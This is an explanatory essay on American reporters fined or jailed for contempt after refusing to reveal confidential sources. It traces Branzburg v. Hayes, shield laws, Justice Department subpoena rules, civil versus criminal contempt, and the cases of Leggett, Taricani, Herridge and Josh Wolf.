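# Journalists Jailed for Protecting Their Sources, and What Makes a Promise of Confidentiality Credible

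## How a promise to a source can end in a contempt order

American reporters often rely on confidential sources, people who will speak only if their names stay secret. A court may later order a reporter to name a source or hand over notes or recordings. If the reporter refuses, a judge can hold the reporter in contempt of court for disobeying the order and impose a fine, jail, or both. A full or limited legal right to refuse such an order is called reporter's privilege, and a statute that grants one is a shield law. Reporters have some version of this right in nearly every state's courts. In federal court the right is weaker, and lawyers still argue about whether it exists. Most of the best-known jailings of recent decades come from federal cases.

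### The promise and the subpoena

Sources want secrecy for ordinary reasons. They may fear for their jobs or safety, fear embarrassment, or want to stay out of someone else's trial. Some have committed crimes and don't want the police to find them.

The leading case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), began with a story in the Louisville *Courier-Journal* on November 15, 1969. The reporter, Paul Branzburg, described two young residents of Jefferson County, Kentucky, who were illegally turning marijuana into hashish and claimed to have made about $5,000 from it in three weeks. A photograph showed a pair of hands above a laboratory table. The story said that Branzburg had promised, at the pair's request, to change their names, so readers learned that he knew who they were.

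The next step is a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents. Prosecutors often use subpoenas to bring witnesses before a grand jury, which hears the prosecutor's evidence in secret and decides whether to charge someone. A criminal defendant can also subpoena a reporter's notes in the hope that they will help the defense, and so can either side in a civil lawsuit. Judges enforce subpoenas because trials and investigations depend on witnesses who would often prefer to say nothing. Under an old maxim, the public "has a right to every man's evidence," with few exceptions. Most people cannot refuse to comply on the grounds that they learned something in confidence.

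Branzburg appeared before the county grand jury and refused to say whom he had seen with marijuana or whom he had seen making it into hashish. A judge ordered him to answer. Kentucky's shield law let a reporter withhold "the source of any information" that he had obtained and published. The Kentucky Court of Appeals held that this protected the name of someone who had told a reporter something, but not what the reporter had seen for himself, including who was there. Branzburg's sources were the people he had watched, so the law did not protect their identities.

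When a second grand jury summoned Branzburg, this time over a story about drug users in Frankfort, he filed a motion to quash, which asks a judge to cancel a subpoena. His lawyers argued that because grand juries meet in secret, his sources would have no way to tell whether he had kept his word, and might stop trusting him even if he had. He lost that motion too, although the judge limited the questions to crimes Branzburg had seen.

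### *Branzburg v. Hayes*

The Supreme Court heard Branzburg's two cases together with those of two other reporters. Paul Pappas, a television newsman, had gone into a Black Panther headquarters in New Bedford, Massachusetts, after agreeing to disclose nothing he saw or heard there except a police raid. No raid came and he wrote no story, but two months later a grand jury asked him what had happened inside. Earl Caldwell, who covered the Panthers for the *New York Times*, refused even to enter the grand jury room. A judge held him in contempt, but a federal appeals court ruled in his favor.

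None of the three claimed an absolute right to silence. They asked that the government first show that the reporter had relevant information, that it could not get the information elsewhere, and that its need was compelling.

The Court ruled against the reporters by five votes to four. Justice Byron White, writing for the majority, first noted that nobody was stopping the press from publishing anything or from using confidential sources. He reasoned that the reporters had the same duty as every other citizen to answer a grand jury's relevant questions, and that the First Amendment does not excuse the press from general laws merely because those laws make its work harder.

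White then took up the claim that sources would stop talking to reporters. He thought the evidence was thin, though he did not call the claim irrational. Estimates of the effect varied widely, and the surveys mostly recorded how reporters, who had an interest in the answer, predicted their sources would act. Courts had been rejecting reporters' claims of privilege since at least the 1890s, no one had raised the First Amendment argument until 1958, and the press had flourished anyway. Even if some innocent informants did stop talking, White would not put possible future news about crime ahead of prosecuting crimes already committed. He had even less sympathy for sources who were criminals themselves, and he thought a promise to conceal a crime had very little merit as public policy.

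White also had practical objections to the limited privilege that the reporters wanted. Judges would have to decide who counts as a reporter, though press freedom belongs as much to "the lonely pamphleteer" as to a big newspaper. They would also have to decide which crimes were serious enough to justify questioning reporters. White argued that a limited privilege might not reassure sources anyway, because a judge could still unmask them after weighing the circumstances. If sources were as nervous as the reporters said, only an absolute privilege would calm them.

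That last argument has some merit, because a source must decide whether to talk long before a judge weighs the matter. Justice Potter Stewart, dissenting with Justices William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall, drew the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. He argued that an official who has seen corruption but committed no crime will now know that a grand jury can force the reporter to name her, and she may well keep quiet. Stewart conceded that nobody could measure the effect precisely, but wrote that the Court had never required such proof in other First Amendment cases. He thought common sense and the reporters' affidavits were enough. Neither side had much direct evidence from sources, who are hard to survey.

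Stewart would have required the government, before it could make a reporter reveal confidences to a grand jury, to

1. show probable cause to believe that the reporter has information clearly relevant to a specific probable crime;
2. demonstrate that it cannot get the information by other means that do less damage to First Amendment rights; and
3. demonstrate "a compelling and overriding interest in the information."

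Justice William O. Douglas, the fourth dissenter, rejected any test. He thought a reporter had an absolute right not to appear before a grand jury unless personally implicated in a crime.

Justice Lewis Powell's short concurrence, which Stewart called "enigmatic," caused trouble for later courts. Powell joined White's opinion and supplied the fifth vote, but his concurrence "almost read like a dissent," according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Branzburg v. Hayes* entry. He stressed how limited the holding was. A reporter could still go to a judge if the questions had only a "remote and tenuous relationship" to the investigation, or if they touched on confidential sources "without a legitimate need of law enforcement." The judge should then balance press freedom against the duty to testify, case by case.

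Lower courts could read the votes in two ways. A reporter's lawyer can add Powell to the four dissenters and count five justices who favored some protection for sources. A prosecutor can reply that Powell joined White's opinion, which flatly rejected a privilege, and that in a footnote he rejected Stewart's test as too heavy a burden on the government. The prosecutor's argument seems stronger to me for grand juries. But White wrote about grand juries and criminal trials, and a private lawsuit for money involves no crime to solve. Many federal courts have therefore used something like Stewart's test in civil cases, while reporters facing federal grand juries have mostly lost.

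### State shield laws and the missing federal one

White said that Congress could write a privilege as narrow or as broad as it liked, and that the states could do the same. In 1972 most states had no shield law. Now almost all of them, and the District of Columbia, have either a shield law or a privilege that their courts recognize, according to *It's time to pass the PRESS Act* by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, a nonprofit that gives journalists legal help. The laws vary, and as Branzburg found, a statute that covers sources may not cover everything a reporter has witnessed. A state statute also doesn't bind a federal grand jury, which works under federal law.

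Congress has never passed a federal equivalent. The current proposal, the PRESS Act (Protect Reporters from Exploitative State Spying Act), would stop federal courts and agencies, with narrow exceptions, from forcing journalists to reveal their sources. It would also stop the government from identifying those sources through email providers and other technology companies. The House passed the bill unanimously, but it died in the Senate in December 2024 when Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas blocked it, as the media critic Dan Kennedy recounts in *PRESS Act*. Donald Trump, who had just won the presidential election, had told Republicans to kill it. The bill was still not law on November 6, 2026, when the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *New Congress must prioritize press freedom* urged the newly elected Congress to take it up.

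### The Justice Department's own limits

Federal prosecutors do have rules that their own department wrote. The first version dates from 1970, when the Branzburg cases were on their way to the Supreme Court. Prosecutors were to seek information elsewhere before turning to the press, and to get the Attorney General's express approval before subpoenaing a reporter. White cited these rules as a reason to think the reporters might not need a constitutional privilege.

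In 2021 it came out that prosecutors had used sweeping subpoenas and court orders to get reporters' phone and email records in three leak investigations. Attorney General Merrick Garland responded by sharply tightening the Justice Department's half-century-old news media guidelines. His new policy, which became a formal regulation in 2022, barred subpoenas, search warrants and similar orders against the news media, with narrow exceptions, as Brown and Rottman (2023) explain in *The Nuts and Bolts of the Revised Justice Dept. News Media Guidelines*.

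Attorney General Pam Bondi revoked Garland's policy on April 25, 2025, and a week later the Department of Justice's *Policy Regarding Obtaining Information From, or Records of, Members of the News Media* (2025) replaced the regulation with a modified version of the 2014 one. The department said the 2022 limits had "unduly hindered" its efforts to subpoena journalists who had coordinated with federal employees to leak protected material.

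Under the 2025 rule, a prosecutor who wants to subpoena an unwilling reporter about newsgathering normally needs the Attorney General's approval. In deciding, the Attorney General is supposed to consider whether

- there are reasonable grounds, from other evidence, to think that a crime has occurred and that the information is essential to the case;
- the government has made all reasonable attempts to get it elsewhere;
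- prosecutors have tried to negotiate with the reporter, unless that would be dangerous or would threaten the investigation; and
- the subpoena is narrow in subject and period.

A separate paragraph covers leaks of classified or national defense information. The Attorney General may authorize subpoenas to reporters, or for their phone and email records, if the head of the agency concerned certifies that the leak did significant harm and that the material was properly classified, and still supports the investigation.

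On paper, the rule still restrains prosecutors considerably, and it describes subpoenas to unwilling reporters as "extraordinary measures." The main loss is that what was nearly a ban now depends on one official's judgment. The policy, which was in the Code of Federal Regulations under the same title in August 2026, also gives reporters no right that they can enforce in court. A prosecutor who skips the Attorney General's approval risks a reprimand or other discipline from the department. The protection therefore depends on whether the current administration wants to keep it, and a source who speaks under one Attorney General may face the rules of the next. In July 2026 the department subpoenaed four *New York Times* reporters and then withdrew the subpoenas, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Subpoenas of New York Times Reporters (2026)*. The rule also doesn't apply outside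 the Justice Department, so state prosecutors, criminal defendants and people with private lawsuits can ignore it.

### Refusal and contempt

A private citizen, Yanping Chen, sought the identity of Catherine Herridge's source. In 2017 Herridge, then at Fox News, reported on an FBI investigation into whether Chen, a scientist who ran an online university in Virginia, had concealed past service in the Chinese military. The government never charged Chen. She sued the FBI and the Justice Department under the Privacy Act, which lets people claim compensation when the government mishandles information about them, and in 2022 she subpoenaed Herridge to learn who the source was. A judge ordered Herridge to answer. She refused, and the judge held her in contempt and fined her $800 a day.

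*The Supreme Court Has a Chance to Defend Confidential Sources* (Stern, 2026) describes the case as of late November 2026. In August, a judge had suspended the fine while Herridge asked the Supreme Court to hear her case, and had returned the $14,400 she had already paid for 18 days. If the Court declines, the fines will resume, and Herridge could be jailed if she still refuses to answer. Seth Stern, the director of advocacy at the Freedom of the Press Foundation, openly sides with Herridge. He notes that Chen might recover as little as $1,000, and argues that no individual's compensation is worth the damage to investigative reporting. Chen could fairly answer that if officials did break the law by leaking information about her, Herridge may be the only person who can help her prove it.

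Confinement for contempt can serve either to force an answer or to punish the refusal to give one. Five cases, with the terms given in the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Journalists jailed or fined for refusing to identify confidential sources*, come up most often:

- Myron Farber of the *New York Times* spent 40 days in jail in 1978 for refusing to turn over his notes about a doctor accused of murdering five patients.
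- Vanessa Leggett, who was researching a book about a Houston murder, went to jail in 2001 and stayed there for 168 days because she would not give a federal grand jury her research or her sources' names.
- Jim Taricani, a television reporter in Providence, Rhode Island, served four months of home confinement after a 2004 contempt conviction for refusing to say who gave him a sealed FBI videotape.
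- Judith Miller of the *New York Times* spent 85 days in jail in 2005 for refusing to testify about her sources in an investigation into who had leaked a CIA operative's name.
- Josh Wolf, a freelance video blogger in San Francisco, went to jail in 2006 for refusing to hand over footage of a protest, got out on bail after a month, and then went back until April 3, 2007.

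## Jail to force an answer and jail as punishment

Vanessa Leggett was jailed for civil contempt and could have left on any of her 168 days there by giving prosecutors her research. Jim Taricani was sentenced to home confinement for criminal contempt, and he could not have ended the confinement early by naming his source. The judge already knew who the source was by the time it began.

### Civil and criminal contempt

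Civil contempt is meant to force a person to obey a court order, and it ends when the person obeys or no longer can. Criminal contempt is a fixed punishment for having disobeyed, and obeying later does not end it. In *Gompers v. Buck's Stove & Range Co.* (1911), the Supreme Court described criminal contempt as "punitive, to vindicate the authority of the court" and civil contempt as "remedial, and for the benefit of the complainant." In a reporter's case, the complainant is whoever wants the information, such as a prosecutor or a party to a lawsuit.

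A judge can hold a reporter in civil contempt and jail her until she answers. Judges often say that she carries the keys to the jail in her own pocket, because she can leave whenever she chooses to talk. For that reason, the judge can jail her without a jury trial or proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Criminal contempt punishes her for refusing, so she gets most of the protections of any other criminal defendant, including a jury if the sentence could exceed six months. If convicted, she learns at sentencing how long she will serve.

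A fine, like a jail term, is civil or criminal depending on how it works, whatever the judge calls it. A daily fine that stops when the reporter answers is civil, since she can avoid the next day's fine by obeying. The Supreme Court explained in *International Union, United Mine Workers v. Bagwell* (1994) that a single fine for past disobedience is criminal, even if it is only $50.

For a reporter who refuses to answer, a daily fine differs from jail in two practical ways. Answering stops the fine from growing but normally doesn't cancel what the reporter already owes. An employer can also pay the fine, but the reporter has to serve any jail time personally.

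The same refusal can lead to both civil and criminal contempt. In 1978, Myron Farber faced one jail term meant to make him yield and another meant to punish him. In *Shillitani v. United States* (1966), the Supreme Court told federal judges to try civil contempt first and to use criminal contempt only if they have good reason to think civil contempt is unsuitable. The Court also explained in that case why civil jailing has an end date.

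### The end of the grand jury and the 18-month limit

Salvatore Shillitani and Andrew Pappadio had refused to answer a federal grand jury's questions even after judges gave them immunity from prosecution. Each got a two-year sentence that he could end at any time by answering. The Court decided that this was civil contempt, so neither man had a right to a jury trial. But the government could no longer hold them, because the grand jury had since finished its work and they could no longer answer its questions.

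Congress put a similar rule into a statute four years later. Under 28 U.S.C. 1826, a federal judge may confine a witness who refuses "without just cause" to testify or provide material, until the witness is willing to do so. The confinement cannot outlast the court proceeding or the grand jury's term, including extensions, and can never exceed 18 months. The statute sets no such limit on fines. State courts have their own rules, and some have held people for much longer.

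A regular federal grand jury sits for up to 18 months, and a judge can extend its term by six more. The time a reporter risks in jail therefore depends partly on how much of the term is left when she refuses to testify. If she refuses in the last weeks, she may be out within the month, but she could be jailed again if prosecutors take the case to another grand jury.

Chelsea Manning's case illustrates that last possibility. Manning, a former army intelligence analyst who had given WikiLeaks a huge collection of government documents, refused in March 2019 to testify to a federal grand jury in Virginia. She left jail after 62 days because the grand jury's term had ended. A week later a judge sent her back for refusing to testify to a new grand jury, and she stayed until March 2020, when the judge found that the grand jury no longer needed her. By then she owed $256,000 in daily fines, which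 he declined to cancel.

A witness who serves the full 18 months can still be prosecuted for criminal contempt. Susan McDougal, a former business partner of Bill Clinton, served the full term between 1996 and 1998 after refusing to answer a grand jury's questions about him. Prosecutors then charged her with criminal contempt, but in 1999 the jury could not agree on a verdict.

### When jail has no realistic chance of working

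A witness may also be so determined that jail will never change her mind. The legal justification for holding her without a criminal trial is that she might give in, so if there is no chance she will, her jailing has become punishment.

The federal appeals court in New York held in *Simkin v. United States* (1983) that a judge must decide whether there is still a realistic possibility that more confinement will make the particular witness testify. If the judge becomes convinced that there is none, the civil confinement should end. The government can still prosecute the witness for criminal contempt.

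This is less generous than it sounds, because the witness has to persuade the judge, who has very wide discretion in deciding whether to believe her. Her word alone may not be enough, since almost anyone jailed for refusing to answer will say she intends to keep refusing. The court also thought that because Congress had set a maximum of 18 months, appeals courts should hesitate to find that jail had stopped being coercive any sooner. That makes some sense as a rule of thumb, but Congress set one maximum for everyone, and a judge can infer very little from it about when a particular person will give in.

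State courts without an 18-month limit have needed the rule more. Gerardo Catena, a reputed organized crime figure, was jailed in New Jersey in 1970 for refusing to answer a state commission's questions. In 1974, in *Catena v. Seidl*, the New Jersey Supreme Court sent his case back to the lower court to determine whether there was a substantial likelihood that more jail would make him talk. A year later it agreed with the lower court that there was not. By then Catena was in his seventies and had refused to answer for five years.

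Other judges have doubted that the Constitution requires any such release. In *Chadwick v. Janecka* (2002), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia considered the case of H. Beatty Chadwick, whom a Pennsylvania judge had jailed during his divorce for failing to hand over about $2.5 million. Chadwick had been in jail for nearly seven years and argued that he would clearly never comply. Judge Samuel Alito, later a Supreme Court justice, wrote that a man who is able to obey has no right to go free merely because he keeps refusing. Chadwick stayed in jail until 2009.

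Alito's position is appealing because if judges must free witnesses who will never talk, the most stubborn get out first and the wavering stay in. I think the best answer is in *Simkin*. Prosecutors who want to punish defiance can charge the witness with criminal contempt, and if they prove it, she gets a fixed sentence. Chadwick's case was also different because the court wanted money back, which would be just as useful later, while a grand jury or trial needs testimony by a certain date.

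In 1990, a judge jailed Texas reporter Libby Averyt of the *Corpus Christi Caller-Times* for refusing to turn over unpublished information from a jailhouse interview. The judge released her after a weekend, convinced that she would never turn it over, according to the Reporters Committee's list of jailed journalists. The reasoning was similar to that in *Simkin*, and Averyt did not have to win an argument about reporter's privilege to be released.

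But she depended on that judge. Another judge might have taken months to reach the same conclusion, or suspected that a reporter who vows silence in public is partly performing. A witness who knows when the grand jury's term ends may also hold out more firmly as the date approaches, which makes her resolve harder to gauge. Leggett seems to have been as determined as Averyt, but she spent five and a half months in jail.

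### Vanessa Leggett

In April 1997 someone shot and killed Doris Angleton in Houston. Texas prosecutors charged her husband, Robert, a millionaire bookmaker, and his brother, Roger. Roger killed himself in the county jail in February 1998, and a state jury acquitted Robert. Federal prosecutors then began their own investigation. They could do so despite the acquittal because the federal and state governments may each prosecute violations of their own laws.

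Leggett taught at a local college and was writing a book about the murder. The News Media & The Law's *Author jailed for refusing to turn over notes* (2001) recounts that she had interviewed dozens of people connected with the case, reportedly including Roger before his death. The federal grand jury subpoenaed her material. On July 6, 2001, Judge Melinda Harmon refused to quash the subpoena, ruling that the federal appeals court for Texas recognized no privilege for journalists in criminal cases, even for confidential information. Two weeks later Harmon held Leggett in contempt, and Leggett reported to jail. The appeals court refused her lawyer's request to release her while she appealed, but agreed to hear the appeal quickly.

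The appeals court ruled against her that August. The judges doubted whether she was a journalist, since she had published very little and had no employer or contract for the book. They assumed for the sake of argument that she could claim whatever privilege a journalist had, but held that it would not protect her from a grand jury subpoena unless the government was using the subpoena to harass her.

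The doubt about Leggett's profession did not decide the case. A staff reporter at a large newspaper would probably have lost too, because no federal appeals court appears to recognize a reporter's privilege before a grand jury, at least without bad faith by the government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reporter's Privilege and Government Employee Confidential Sources* (2026). Who counts as a journalist matters more in other kinds of cases, where some courts have extended the privilege to book authors and academics. Leggett, a first-time author with no newsroom or publisher, was about as close to Justice White's lonely pamphleteer as a modern case is likely to get.

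Leggett got out early on January 4, 2002, the day after the grand jury's term ended, because there was no longer a grand jury to which she could give her notes. No judge had accepted her First Amendment argument or decided that more time in jail would not persuade her. Prosecutors had told the court that they still intended to seek her testimony, and she could have faced another subpoena from a new grand jury or at a trial. "If that's what it takes, that's what it takes," she said of going back to jail, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Vanessa Leggett released from jail after 168 days*.

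It did not come to that. Later in January a new federal grand jury indicted Robert Angleton without her material, which weakens the case for having jailed her. Prosecutors still had good reason to want her interviews, because an indictment requires only probable cause and one jury had already acquitted Angleton. But Justice Stewart's proposed test in *Branzburg* would have required them to look elsewhere first, and here that would apparently have been enough to get an indictment.

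### Jim Taricani

Taricani worked for WJAR, a television station in Providence, Rhode Island. In February 2001 he broadcast part of an FBI videotape in which Frank Corrente, a top aide to Mayor Vincent "Buddy" Cianci, took a cash bribe from a businessman who was secretly working with the FBI. The tape was evidence in a federal corruption investigation. Judge Ernest Torres had ordered the lawyers in the case not to release such tapes before trial, to protect the defendants' chance of an unbiased jury.

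That order did not bind Taricani, and nobody charged him with a crime for airing the tape. But whoever gave it to him had probably disobeyed the judge. Torres appointed a special prosecutor, Marc DeSisto, to find out who it was. DeSisto questioned other people who might have known and then questioned Taricani, who refused to name his source.

In March 2004 Torres held Taricani in civil contempt and set a fine of $1,000 a day, which he suspended during an appeal. The federal appeals court in Boston upheld the order in June. It found that the source's identity was highly relevant to a criminal investigation conducted in good faith, and that DeSisto had made reasonable efforts to learn it in other ways. The fines started in August. By early November Taricani had still told DeSisto nothing, and the fines had reached $85,000, which the station's owner, NBC, paid.

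Torres concluded that more fines would not work. Federal law allowed him to try civil jail next, but he stopped the fines and began a criminal contempt case instead. On November 18 he found Taricani guilty. Taricani had no right to a jury because he faced no more than six months in jail.

Torres first tried to force an answer and, when that failed, punished the refusal, which is the order the Supreme Court had recommended in *Shillitani*. The case also shows that the *Simkin* rule may not spare a reporter from punishment, even if she convinces a judge that she will never talk. Averyt went home, but Taricani, who had made the same point over 85 days, ended up with a criminal conviction.

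Before Torres passed sentence, the source came forward. He was Joseph Bevilacqua Jr., a lawyer for one of the defendants in the corruption investigation, so the order had barred him from releasing the tape. If Taricani had still been in civil contempt, the fines would have lost their purpose, because he had nothing left to reveal. But the criminal case went ahead, and on December 9 Torres sentenced Taricani to six months of home confinement. Torres said he would have chosen prison if not for Taricani's health. Taricani had received a heart transplant some years earlier, and prison would have exposed him to infections. Torres released him after four months.

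Bevilacqua said that he had never asked for confidentiality. If so, Taricani had accepted a conviction to give him protection he hadn't requested. Taricani said that Bevilacqua had insisted on confidentiality and had held him to the promise while the fines mounted.

Taricani's account seems much more likely. Bevilacqua had strong reasons to keep his name secret, since he was a lawyer defying a judge's order and had earlier denied under oath that he was the source. He later pleaded guilty to perjury and criminal contempt and was sentenced to 18 months in prison. Taricani had his own reputation to think about, and there is little anyone else can check in a spoken agreement between two people. But it is hard to see why he would have kept quiet for so long if he had made no promise.

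### Catherine Herridge

Herridge's case is the current test of civil contempt against a reporter, and so far the only penalty has been a fine. Fox News's 2017 coverage of Yanping Chen included a record of an FBI interview with Chen's daughter, family photographs that agents had seized from Chen's home, and information from her immigration papers. According to the lawsuit described in *Supreme Court refuses to halt $800-a-day fine for ex-Fox News reporter* (Whitehurst and Tucker, 2026), the coverage led to hate mail and death threats.

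Chen spent years looking for the leaker before she turned to Herridge. Her lawyers questioned 18 current and former government employees under oath, sent more than a dozen subpoenas to outsiders, and collected sworn statements from 22 officials connected with the investigation. In June 2022 she subpoenaed Herridge, Fox and two producers. The producers gave sworn statements, and Chen dropped their subpoenas. Judge Christopher Cooper canceled the demand for Herridge's documents but ordered her to testify, and he put off deciding whether Fox would have to provide anything. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Supreme Court denies relief to journalist facing contempt fines* notes that Herridge had told the court she had not shared her sources' names with anyone at Fox.

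Herridge tried to appeal immediately, but the courts told her that she would first have to disobey the order and be in contempt. In September 2023 she sat for questioning, refused to identify her source or say how she got the material, and explained that she was refusing so that she could appeal. Contempt in this kind of case is partly a procedural step, because a reporter who thinks the order is unlawful has to risk a penalty before a higher court will review it. If she answers instead, winning later will not make the name secret again.

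Cooper held Herridge in civil contempt on February 29, 2024, but suspended the $800-a-day fine during the appeal. He wrote that he did not hold her in contempt lightly, but that the court had its own role in "upholding the law and safeguarding judicial authority," according to the ABA Journal. The fine was civil because Herridge could stop it at any time by answering, although "safeguarding judicial authority" sounds more like the purpose of criminal contempt.

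#### The appeals ruling

The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the contempt order on September 30, 2025. Unlike Leggett, Herridge did have a privilege to rely on, because in civil lawsuits that court recognizes a limited one. Judge Katsas (2025), in *Yanping Chen v. Federal Bureau of Investigation*, explained that a person suing can overcome it by showing two things:

1. the information is central to the case; and
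2. the person has exhausted every reasonable alternative source for it.

Herridge did not dispute on appeal that Chen had shown both. She argued first that Chen's lawsuit was frivolous, because most of the harm came from the Defense Department's separate decision to stop funding tuition at Chen's school and almost all of the reporting came from other material. Katsas agreed that a frivolous lawsuit would not justify unmasking a source. But Herridge's argument did not account for all of the harm or all of the reporting. Chen also claimed harm unrelated to the lost funding, and the photographs seized from her home had plausibly come from a Privacy Act violation. Katsas wrote that Chen might win very little, but that this did not make her claim frivolous.

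Herridge argued more broadly that judges should weigh the public value of the reporting against the importance of the lawsuit. She might well win under that approach, given how little money Chen might recover. Katsas replied that his panel had to follow the same court's decision in *Lee v. Department of Justice* (2005), which had ordered reporters to testify without any such weighing. He also declined to create a broader privilege under the federal courts' power to develop rules of evidence. Herridge had pointed to the states' privileges, but Katsas answered that these vary widely, including on whether judges should weigh interests case by case.

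The ruling is hard to fault as an application of *Lee*, but *Lee* may not offer reporters much protection in leak cases. When the leak itself is the wrong, the leaker's name will nearly always be central, and often only the leaker and the reporter know it. A dissenting judge made this point in a 2006 grand jury case about leaks to the *New York Times*, according to a Congressional Research Service summary. He thought the usual test "strikes no balance at all" in leak investigations and would have added a separate look at the public interest, which is close to what Herridge wants.

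Her proposal has a drawback for sources as well as for plaintiffs. A source would have to guess how important a future judge will find both the story and a lawsuit that nobody has filed yet. The two-part test is at least easier to apply, though it usually works against someone leaking government records.

#### The fines and the Supreme Court

The full appeals court declined to rehear the case in May 2026, and on June 23 the original panel refused to put its ruling on hold. Three days later Chief Justice John Roberts temporarily paused the ruling. The Supreme Court lifted the pause on July 2, and only Justice Brett Kavanaugh noted that he would have kept it in place, according to the Court's docket for *Catherine Herridge, Applicant v. Yanping Chen, et al* (2026). The order decided only whether the fines should wait and left open whether the Court would hear Herridge's appeal. Chen's lawyer,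 Andrew Phillips, said that any American in Chen's position was entitled to learn which officials had leaked her private information.

Herridge began paying the fine. Chen, meanwhile, asked Cooper to raise it to $1,500 a day and eventually to $5,000, and to forbid anyone else, including Fox, from paying it for her.

The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2026) filed a brief opposing the request, arguing that the proposed sanctions were "nothing less than punitive." It noted that in *Lee* a judge had rejected even a fine of $1,000 a day as too punitive for a reporter who was not a party to the lawsuit. It also objected to the ban on outside help, arguing that a reporter's privilege exists for sources, publishers and the public as well as the reporter.

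Chen had a better argument for barring others from paying the reporter's fine than the committee allowed. A fine paid by a large company puts little pressure on the reporter, as Taricani's case suggests, so it matters who pays if the point of civil contempt is to change her mind. But a reporter facing $5,000 a day alone would owe more than $1.8 million after a year, and most people would have to give in or go bankrupt. At some point the fine does more to ruin a person than to persuade her, even if she can still stop it by talking. Cooper had already declined in 2024 to forbid others from paying.

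On August 7 Cooper suspended the fine again and ordered the return of the $14,400 Herridge had paid. Such a refund is unusual for a daily fine, but he decided that his original suspension should cover this stage of the case too. He also refused to raise the fine to $5,000, according to a statement by Herridge reprinted in *Day Fines Against Investigative Journalist Catherine Herridge* (2026). Fox, which Herridge left years ago, has continued to pay her legal fees.

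Her petition asks the Supreme Court to settle how far the First Amendment protects confidential sources, a question the Court has not addressed directly since *Branzburg*. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press filed a brief supporting her on November 6, 2026, according to its case page, *Chen v. FBI* (2024). On December 2, Judith Miller, who was jailed over her own sources in 2005, wrote in City Journal's *Catherine Herridge and What's at Stake for Investigative Journalism* that the justices would probably decide that week whether to take the case. The Court had not announced a decision by December 5.

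If they turn her down and she still refuses to answer, Cooper could let the $800 daily fines run, at $292,000 a year, with no statutory limit except the end of the lawsuit. He could also jail her to force an answer, but only until the lawsuit ends and for no more than 18 months. If he became convinced that neither would work, he could begin a criminal case, as Torres did.

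## What the reporter promised, and whether it binds against a court order

Whether a promise of confidentiality can justify defying a court depends partly on what the reporter promised and to whom. Herridge is protecting a source's name, but other reporters have gone to jail over notes, letters and video, some of which came from people who had never asked anyone to keep it secret.

### Names, notes and outtakes

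Reporters have refused to hand over

- the name of a confidential source;
- unpublished material that could identify a confidential source, such as interview notes or a letter; and
- unpublished material that involves no confidential source, such as video of a public event or the unused part of an on-the-record interview.

A promise to keep a source's name secret also has to cover anything that would reveal it. A source isn't protected if the reporter stays silent but hands over a letter in the source's handwriting. The promise doesn't cover the unused part of an on-the-record interview, because the reporter never promised to keep that private.

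Reporters still have a reason to protect unpublished notes and outtakes, because if lawyers and prosecutors can routinely collect them, people may start to see reporters as evidence gatherers and avoid talking to them. The shield laws of California, New York and New Jersey cover unpublished material as well as sources. According to a column in the National Law Journal, notes and outtakes are not confidential in the way that a confession to a priest is, and legislatures included them to protect newsgathering as a whole. That is a sensible reason for a statute, but a reporter who goes to jail over outtakes is defending a professional policy rather than a promise to a source.

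One notebook can contain all of this material, so a reporter who hands it over may have to black out some names first.

### Josh Wolf

In July 2005 Wolf, a freelance video blogger who called himself an anarchist, filmed a protest in San Francisco against the Group of Eight, a club of rich countries. Prosecutors said someone fractured a police officer's skull during the protest and someone damaged a police car. Wolf sold some of the footage to local television stations and posted an edited version on his blog. A federal grand jury then subpoenaed him to testify and hand over everything he had shot.

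State courts normally handle attacks on city police officers, and California's shield law might have protected Wolf there. He lost that protection when federal prosecutors took the case on the grounds that federal money had helped pay for the police car. The Register (2007) called this a "thin premise," but it had some legal basis, because federal law makes it a crime to set fire to the property of an organization that receives federal aid. Wolf said in Democracy Now!'s *Imprisoned Journalist Josh Wolf Released After Record 225 Days in Jail* that he thought prosecutors had used the federal money to get around the shield law.

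A judge held Wolf in civil contempt, and he went to jail on August 1, 2006. He got bail a month later, lost his appeal on September 8, and went back to jail later that month. In January his lawyers argued that more jail time would not make him comply, but the judge refused to release him (Soja, 2007, *A prisoner no longer*).

Wolf thought the law should protect his unpublished footage from the subpoena, but he objected more strongly to testifying. "Journalists absolutely have to remain independent of law enforcement," he told the *San Francisco Chronicle*, because otherwise people would never trust them. The union CWA, which represents many newspaper reporters, published praise of him for upholding the principle that journalists should not be investigators for the government. One of his lawyers, Jim Wheaton, raised the problem of grand jury secrecy, as Branzburg's lawyers had. He said the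 anarchists whose trust Wolf had earned would never know what he had told the grand jury.

#### The terms of release

The judge eventually sent the two sides to mediation, and they reached a deal on April 2, 2007:

- Wolf posted all of his footage on his website and filed a copy with the court on a DVD.
- He answered "no," in a sworn statement, to two questions that prosecutors had shown him in advance.
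- Prosecutors gave assurances that they would not call him to testify under the existing subpoena.
- The release was "without prejudice," so the government could in theory subpoena him again.

According to Soja, prosecutors wanted to know whether Wolf had seen or knew anything about the officer's injury or the damage to the car. Wolf remembered the question about the officer a little differently. He recalled being asked whether he could identify the person the officer had been chasing. He said he had no idea who it was, and that he could not have seen anyone attack the car because he was filming the officer's partner at the time.

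He left prison the next day, after 226 days, which beat Leggett's record of 168.

Both sides claimed victory. The U.S. attorney's office said Wolf had turned over exactly what the government had wanted all along (Hansen, 2007, *Wolf Leaves Prison; Prosecutor Gets Footage*). But the subpoena had also demanded his testimony. Wolf said that his side had raised much the same deal in November and that prosecutors had insisted on full compliance. If so, he spent his last few months in jail because prosecutors wanted testimony that they later stopped demanding.

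In a statement that John Stauber posted on the website of the media watchdog group he founded, Wolf claimed he had got what he wanted "from day one." This was somewhat generous too, since he had originally refused to hand over the footage and had now done so.

Still, the deal separates what he had good reason to protect from what he didn't. He said the tape contained nothing sensitive. He had filmed people in public and had already broadcast some of the footage, so it is hard to see whom he would have betrayed by releasing the rest. Testifying about who had marched would have affected people who trusted him, although in his statement he cited his code of ethics, not a promise to anyone in particular.

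He stayed in jail over footage he considered worthless partly for tactical reasons. Once he was in contempt, giving up anything might have persuaded the judge that jail was working and that a little more time there would make him hand over the rest. The rule that a judge should release a witness who will never yield therefore has the side effect of discouraging reporters from compromising, even on the things that matter least to them.

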